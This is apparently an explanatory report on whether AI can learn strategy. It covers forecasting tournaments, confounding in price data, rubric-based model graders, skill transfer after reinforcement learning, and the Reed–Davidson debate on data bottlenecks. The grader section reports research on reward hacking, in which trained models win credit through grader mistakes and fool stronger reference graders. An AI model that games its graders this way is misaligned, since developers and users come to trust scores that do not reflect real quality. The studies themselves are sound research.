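Before anyone can score a set of forecasts, researchers can check whether the forecasts contradict each other. For example, the chance that two events both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one. *OpenForecaster* reports that training on past events reduced contradictions in forecasts for 2025 to 2028 by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, although forecasts for an event and its opposite became less consistent. This check is useful, but consistent forecasts can still all be wrong.

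### Forecasters and machines in 2026

AI now forecasts about as well as the best people, at least on questions that resolve within months. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and machines, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but had thought a year earlier that language models could not compete. AI systems finished first and second in the tournament, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026).

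In a separate Metaculus comparison, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about people with outstanding forecasting records. But the institute last collected their forecasts in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. It planned a new round for the fall of 2026.

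The best systems combine general-purpose models with searches for recent news and sometimes special training, so their progress doesn't show how much learning from outcomes contributed. But a government with such a system could get a thousand good forecasts a day, which no team of ten professionals could provide.

### What would happen if we did it

A leader needs to know what an action would cause, which even a good forecaster may not know. Suppose each of 200 companies faces either strong or weak demand, and some cut their prices.

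| | Cut prices | Kept prices |
|---|---|---|
| Strong demand: companies that grew | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Weak demand: companies that grew | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All companies that grew | 42 of 100 (42%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

If demand is the only other difference between companies that cut prices and those that don't, cutting prices raises a company's chance of growth by ten percentage points in either market. But companies mostly cut prices when demand is weak, so those that did grew less often overall. A forecaster who knows only that a company has cut its prices should put its chance of growth at 42%, because that forecast has the best expected Brier score. It would still be a mistake to advise a company to keep its prices high based on the same figures.

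Anyone who knows about demand can correct for it by comparing companies in the same market. In politics the hidden cause may be something nobody recorded, such as what a president learned in a private conversation. Asking for conditional forecasts ("if we impose sanctions, will the war end within a year?") helps only partly. The forecast can be checked only if the government imposes sanctions, and even then nobody finds out what would have happened without them.

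Experiments solve this problem by assigning actions at random. Companies can do this for small decisions, as in the trial of the sales agent Javo on website visitors. That trial could show which agent sold more, but not whether the company should be in that business or how a rival would respond. A retailer with 1,000 shops can test a new price in half of them. Mergers and alliances can't be tested this way because they commit the whole company or country.

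Financial trading comes closer to a strategic decision that can be scored quickly. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, an early study of training on resolved questions, included a simulation in which a small trained model traded on Polymarket. A trader with better probabilities than the market can profit without knowing what causes anything, and a small bet hardly changes the price. The chief executive of a large company has neither advantage, because customers, staff and competitors react to what the company does. A simulation of the company would have to include those reactions, and an AI that practised in it would learn whatever the simulation's designers assumed about them, as with the simulated customers who never walk away.

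## Model graders and transfer from domains with fast feedback

A developer who wants an AI to be good at business strategy cannot wait ten years to score each plan, so developers already have another AI model score a plan as soon as the learner has written it. They also train the learner on mathematics, code or games, where feedback is fast, and count on the skill carrying over.

### From a rubric to a reward

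A model grader usually works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. It decides which criteria an attempt meets, and the program computes

reward = weight of the criteria met / total weight

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for mentioning a heart attack, 3 for advising the person to call an ambulance and 2 for explaining why. An answer that mentions a heart attack and advises calling an ambulance but doesn't explain why scores 8 out of 10, or 0.8.

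A model grader produces a graded score within seconds for any task someone can describe. But it reads a plan without seeing the plan's results, so its score is still what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement, made by a model instead of a person.

The grader's standards often come from people too. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to reword questions so that a search engine finds the right passage. Experts graded about 100 rewordings and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four criteria that a grader could apply to a training set of 79,000 questions. The final reward combined the grader's score with a direct check of whether the search had found the answer. It gave different scores to attempts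 at the same question in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass/fail reward, and improved the search results by up to 6%. Expert judgement on a small sample can therefore guide training on a much larger set, but the method still depends on human data.

### Gaming the grader and gaming the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical and science questions, using grades from either a weaker or a stronger grader. A panel of three leading models checked the grades. Before training, the weaker grader disagreed with the panel on about 17% of the medical criteria. As training went on, more of the model's gains under this grader came from grading mistakes. Early in training, the panel unanimously rejected the credit for 39% of the medical criteria the model had newly been marked as meeting. By the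 end, it rejected 65%. The most common mistake was to give full credit when a criterion required two things and the answer contained only one.

With the weaker grader, the learner's score on a separate medical test peaked after 200 training steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the grader's rewards kept rising. With the better grader, the share of false credits stayed between 15% and 21%, and the test score improved until the end of training.

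Even the better grader could not make up for an incomplete rubric. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it chose the trained model's answer for 86% of questions, but without the rubric it chose the untrained model's answer for 78%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less accurate and less relevant. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, which are much easier to list than every way an answer can go wrong. A business plan could likewise fail even if it earned full marks for its budget, list of risks and section on competitors.

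In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, graders that reason before scoring did not solve the problem either. The learner's answers fooled even the stronger model used as the reference, and won 89.6% of comparisons in the creative-writing part of a public benchmark.

Changing the rubric during training can keep a model improving for longer. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write stories, with a frozen copy of itself as grader. The copy compared eight stories in pairs, and each story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The researchers added a new criterion every 100 steps, because training on a single criterion improved the stories overall for about that long and then made them worse. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. With a fixed rubric,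 the gains levelled off much sooner.

This works because recognising a good story is easier than writing one. A model that writes a good story once in eight attempts can often pick it out, and training then makes such stories more common. Training narrowed the gap with a model from the same family 3.5 times its size, but the trained model still won only 28% of comparisons against it.

### What a grader can pass on

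Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied what a model learns from its grader. In 814 training runs, small models practised answering factual questions. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the chance of acceptance was above one half. Some graders had the answer key, and one was a far stronger model, yet their knowledge added only about one correct answer per hundred new questions. A reward can only select among answers the learner already gives, and practice on the capital of Kazakhstan does not help a model name the capital of Peru.

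The graders' biases spread much further. One strict grader rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as South Vietnam. Afterwards the learner replied "I don't know" for 98% of the former states whose capitals it could name before. With those words blocked, it gave the right capital in 94% of these cases. The learner's overall accuracy and its rate of "I don't know" answers did not reveal the loss. A majority vote of five graders did similar damage because the graders shared a bias.

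Several graders can be better than one if their errors differ. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) found that averaging the graders' scores was no better than using the best individual grader. Giving more weight to confident graders and ignoring attempts on which the graders strongly disagreed worked better than any individual grader on a medical test and a science test.

A grader's ability does not always limit the learner, since a learner can write a better story than its grader could, as long as the grader scores that story higher. It does limit the learner when the text of an answer is not enough to tell whether the answer is good. For example, if a grader wrongly predicts that price cuts always start ruinous price wars, only results from real sales could correct it.

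### Whether a trained skill carries over

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two ways for an AI to become good at a task. Developers can train it on that task, as with AlphaZero and Go, or it can generalise from other tasks, as people do when they start a new job. Generalising matters most for work such as running a company, where there is too little data to train on the task itself.

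Researchers have since measured how much training on one kind of task improves performance on others. Yin, Fu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems (*Where and What to Reward?*, 2026). Hu, Zhu and colleagues compared 18 openly available models before and after reinforcement learning (*Breaking Barriers*, 2025). Mehta, Ritchie and Chen trained a much larger model on programming tasks written by experts (*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, 2026). All three work for Surge AI, which supplies such tasks. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) covers training in negotiation.

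| Training | Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 mathematics problems | Short programming tasks | From 58.5% to 82.9% | Yin and colleagues |
| 5,000 mathematics problems | Open-ended conversation | From 4.3% to 29.9%, against 61.2% after training on conversation | Yin and colleagues |
| Mostly mathematics and code | Fields outside the training | Down 3.2 points, while scores in the trained fields rose 2.9 | Hu and colleagues |
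| 1,700 programming tasks | Building complete software systems | From 1 to 5 of 20 | Mehta and colleagues |
| Bargaining over prices in one setting | Bargaining over prices in another | From 0.174 to 0.491 | *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* |

Training on mathematics improved the model's programming, but training on conversation, with a reward model trained on human preferences, raised the programming score almost as much, to 82.3%. Conversation training also improved mathematics nearly as much as mathematics training did. Most of these gains probably came from abilities that the model had already acquired from human text and that either kind of training could bring out, rather than from skills carrying over between domains.

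Hu and colleagues also trained one small model separately on mathematics, code and a mixture of other subjects. Training on mathematics improved results on code and vice versa, but neither reliably helped with law, finance or medicine. Measured transfer depends heavily on the choice of test. Hu and colleagues found a drop of 23 points outside programming for the Absolute Zero model, which had improved at mathematics in its developers' own tests.

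The model apparently carried a way of working from one programming task to another. It earned partial credit for each new requirement it met, but none if it broke a feature that had worked before. Before training, its typical failed attempt on one benchmark already passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. After training, it more often met every requirement, and devised tests from the instructions instead of from its own code. Such habits would be useful in many jobs, though all the evaluations were in software.

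In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. They think training mainly changes which strategies a model chooses, so a model should improve on a new task if it needs a strategy that worked on the training problems, and get worse if training has made the needed strategy less likely. After training, the Qwen model used an average of 2.7 approaches per question, down from 3.2, but 13% of its answers used an approach that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model.

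The results from negotiation and games are more relevant to strategy, but they are modest. Practice in one of two price negotiations helped greatly with the other, but training on job-interview negotiations raised scores in five other settings by an average of only 0.026. *Gym-V* (2026) reports limited gains and some losses in transfer between games that take many turns. It suggests that the losses occur when a model learns a default strategy that is wrong for the new task. Variety in training helps, as in *Stratagem* (2026), where a model that practised several games did best on six of nine benchmarks, with clear gains in competition mathematics.

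Most of these experiments used small models, and leading models may generalise better. Mythos Preview became good at hacking through general coding skill, and general-purpose models out-persuaded expert debaters. But neither case shows that practice on proofs or code makes an AI a good strategist, because hacking is close to programming and the models that out-persuaded debaters were trained on an enormous amount of human argument.

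### Reed's case for practice in the world

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) starts its argument about superintelligence from the limited transfer of trained skills. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to keep improving at tests without becoming comparably better at most work.

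Reed argues that AI becomes good at what it can practise. Developers still build many training environments one at a time, and an engineer may spend a week building one to fix a single observed weakness. Transformer quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company builds such environments, as saying that few experts can design them. To train models against hidden malicious instructions, for example, the company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems.

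Reed adds that the data for practice does not exist for most jobs. Programmers leave behind the code itself, but negotiators and generals mostly leave descriptions of what they did. Training on these descriptions is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games, and a more efficient learner would still lack records of the work itself.

The laboratory also can't generate the missing data, in Reed's view, because it can't score a skill that it doesn't understand. An AI might keep improving on a test of how to become president without getting better at winning elections. Reed adds the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that customers reveal what they want by what they buy. Until someone offers a product, even a perfect copy of today's data would not contain information about how the market will respond, because that information doesn't exist yet.

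Reed concludes that superintelligence in most fields will come only through wide use of AI in the economy, which takes time and gives the owners of data more power than they realise.

### Davidson's case for a better learner

Tom Davidson answers objections of this kind in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Davidson largely accepts that trained networks generalise poorly. A network trained on chess with AlphaZero's learning method can't play Go, but the same method can master both games. The transformer, a network design developed for text, also works for images, sound and the control of robots. Human brains evolved under pressures such as hunting, and people now use them for string theory.

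Automated researchers could therefore develop a better learning method on digital tasks such as code and mathematics, then test it on very different ones, such as a computer game, specialised accounting software and a government IT system. If an AI using the method learned all of these from few examples, it would probably learn physical and commercial work that way too. It would then need about as much real experience as a person, or less. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience for each job. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of such an explosion in AI research.

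Davidson concedes that training data will be harder to improve once AI is better than human experts. Much of the recent improvement has come from those experts and from software that people built, but AI will then have to create better examples itself. Davidson also concedes that AI may become worse at AI research for a while when it invents a new method, and calls this the "paradigm tax". AI understands today's methods partly because people have written millions of explanations, discussions and programs about them, and no such literature exists for a new method.

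These obstacles would slow progress, but Davidson argues that it could still accelerate. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each now takes 50% longer. They take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each still takes half as long as the one before. This assumes that the slowdown factor stays the same. If it doubled with each improvement, multiplying the original times by 1, 2 and 4, all three would take 12 months and progress would not accelerate.

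### How far the analogies go

AlphaZero and the transformer both support Davidson's claim that learning methods carry over from one field to another. But AlphaZero needed tens of millions of games in a perfect simulator to master either chess or Go, and the transformer has needed large collections of data in each new field. Neither example supports the further claim that these methods can make up for scarce data.

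A method can also rely on hidden assumptions about the tasks it will be used for. *One for All* (2026) tested a network that improves at a new task from the experience in its input, without retraining. What it learned on one simulated robot task carried over to related ones, such as picking up objects and placing them on a shelf, but not to pressing a button, which required quite different settings. The tasks were all simulated and fairly similar, so the test was much easier than transferring from accounting software to running a company.

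Human evolution is the better analogy because people do learn new jobs from little data, but it has two weaknesses. First, people designed modern jobs for human learners, who can also draw on years of schooling and explanations from colleagues. Second, human learning ability evolved through selection in the real world over hundreds of thousands of generations. Davidson can reply that engineers work deliberately and measure transfer as they go, whereas mathematical ability was never a target of evolution.

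The human example also suggests what an efficient learner can achieve where results are late. People learn to drive within weeks, but decades of experience do not make statesmen reliably good at ten-year plans. An AI that learned as efficiently as people and had the same experience should be about as good as they are at such plans. To do better, it would need to learn more from each case than people do, or combine the experience of many copies. Ten thousand copies that advised ten thousand companies could share what they learned, which human executives cannot do. But this would require the wide use of AI that Reed describes.

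### Testing Reed's premises

Training on mathematics also improves performance on code, which suggests that AI does not need separate practice in every neighbouring field. Transfer to law, medicine and unfamiliar games was weaker, which fits better with the claim that AI needs practice in each field, although those tests mostly involved small models.

Missing data is a more serious problem, though how serious depends on the job. Davidson's recordings would suit accounting well, because 1,000 accountants would close their books several thousand times in four months. Recordings of 1,000 chief executives would show many meetings but not the outcome of any ten-year plan, and all of them would cover the same four months of the same economy. Recording more executives would not help, because the results of their plans would still lie in the future. Davidson concedes that even for ordinary jobs,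 companies may refuse to hand over the data, since it often gives them an advantage over competitors.

The experiments with model graders support Reed's claim that a laboratory can't reliably score what it doesn't understand. Yue and Vance's learner stopped answering almost all questions in one category, though it could still answer them correctly, and the usual measures did not show this. Similarly, maintainers may reject programs that pass every test. But Reed's claim applies to laboratories that can't check their results against the real world. Davidson's researchers could run some real tests, and in earlier experiments a few real measurements greatly improved a simulator.

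Reed is right that nobody can know in advance how a market will respond to something new. Simulated customers already differ from real ones in ways that matter for sales. But human entrepreneurs can't know in advance either. They launch a product, see how it sells and change it. An AI that did this well could outdo them without simulating the market correctly. Hayek's point therefore implies that learning takes some minimum time, but it doesn't limit how good the learner can become.

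### Observations that would favour each side

Davidson's argument depends on a learning method that does not exist yet, and recent attempts to automate the invention of training methods have fallen well short of human results. It would be most useful to measure how much real experience successive AI systems need to reach a professional's level in a job their developers built no training environments for. Someone would have to choose the jobs after the developers had finished each system, and judge the work by its results instead of by a model grader.

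Davidson would probably be right if AI research sped up and each generation of AI needed far less experience to learn a job, including physical work. The evidence would be especially strong if a system developed only on digital tasks learned to run a factory line or negotiate supply contracts from about as many cases as a human trainee sees. The evidence would favour Reed if test scores rose quickly but AI still needed as much data as before to learn each new job, or if AI improved only in industries where companies already used it.

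Neither result would settle how well AI would make decisions whose outcomes take years to appear. A system that learned supply contracts from 50 negotiations would have 50 outcomes to learn from within a year or so, but it might have none for a ten-year alliance.
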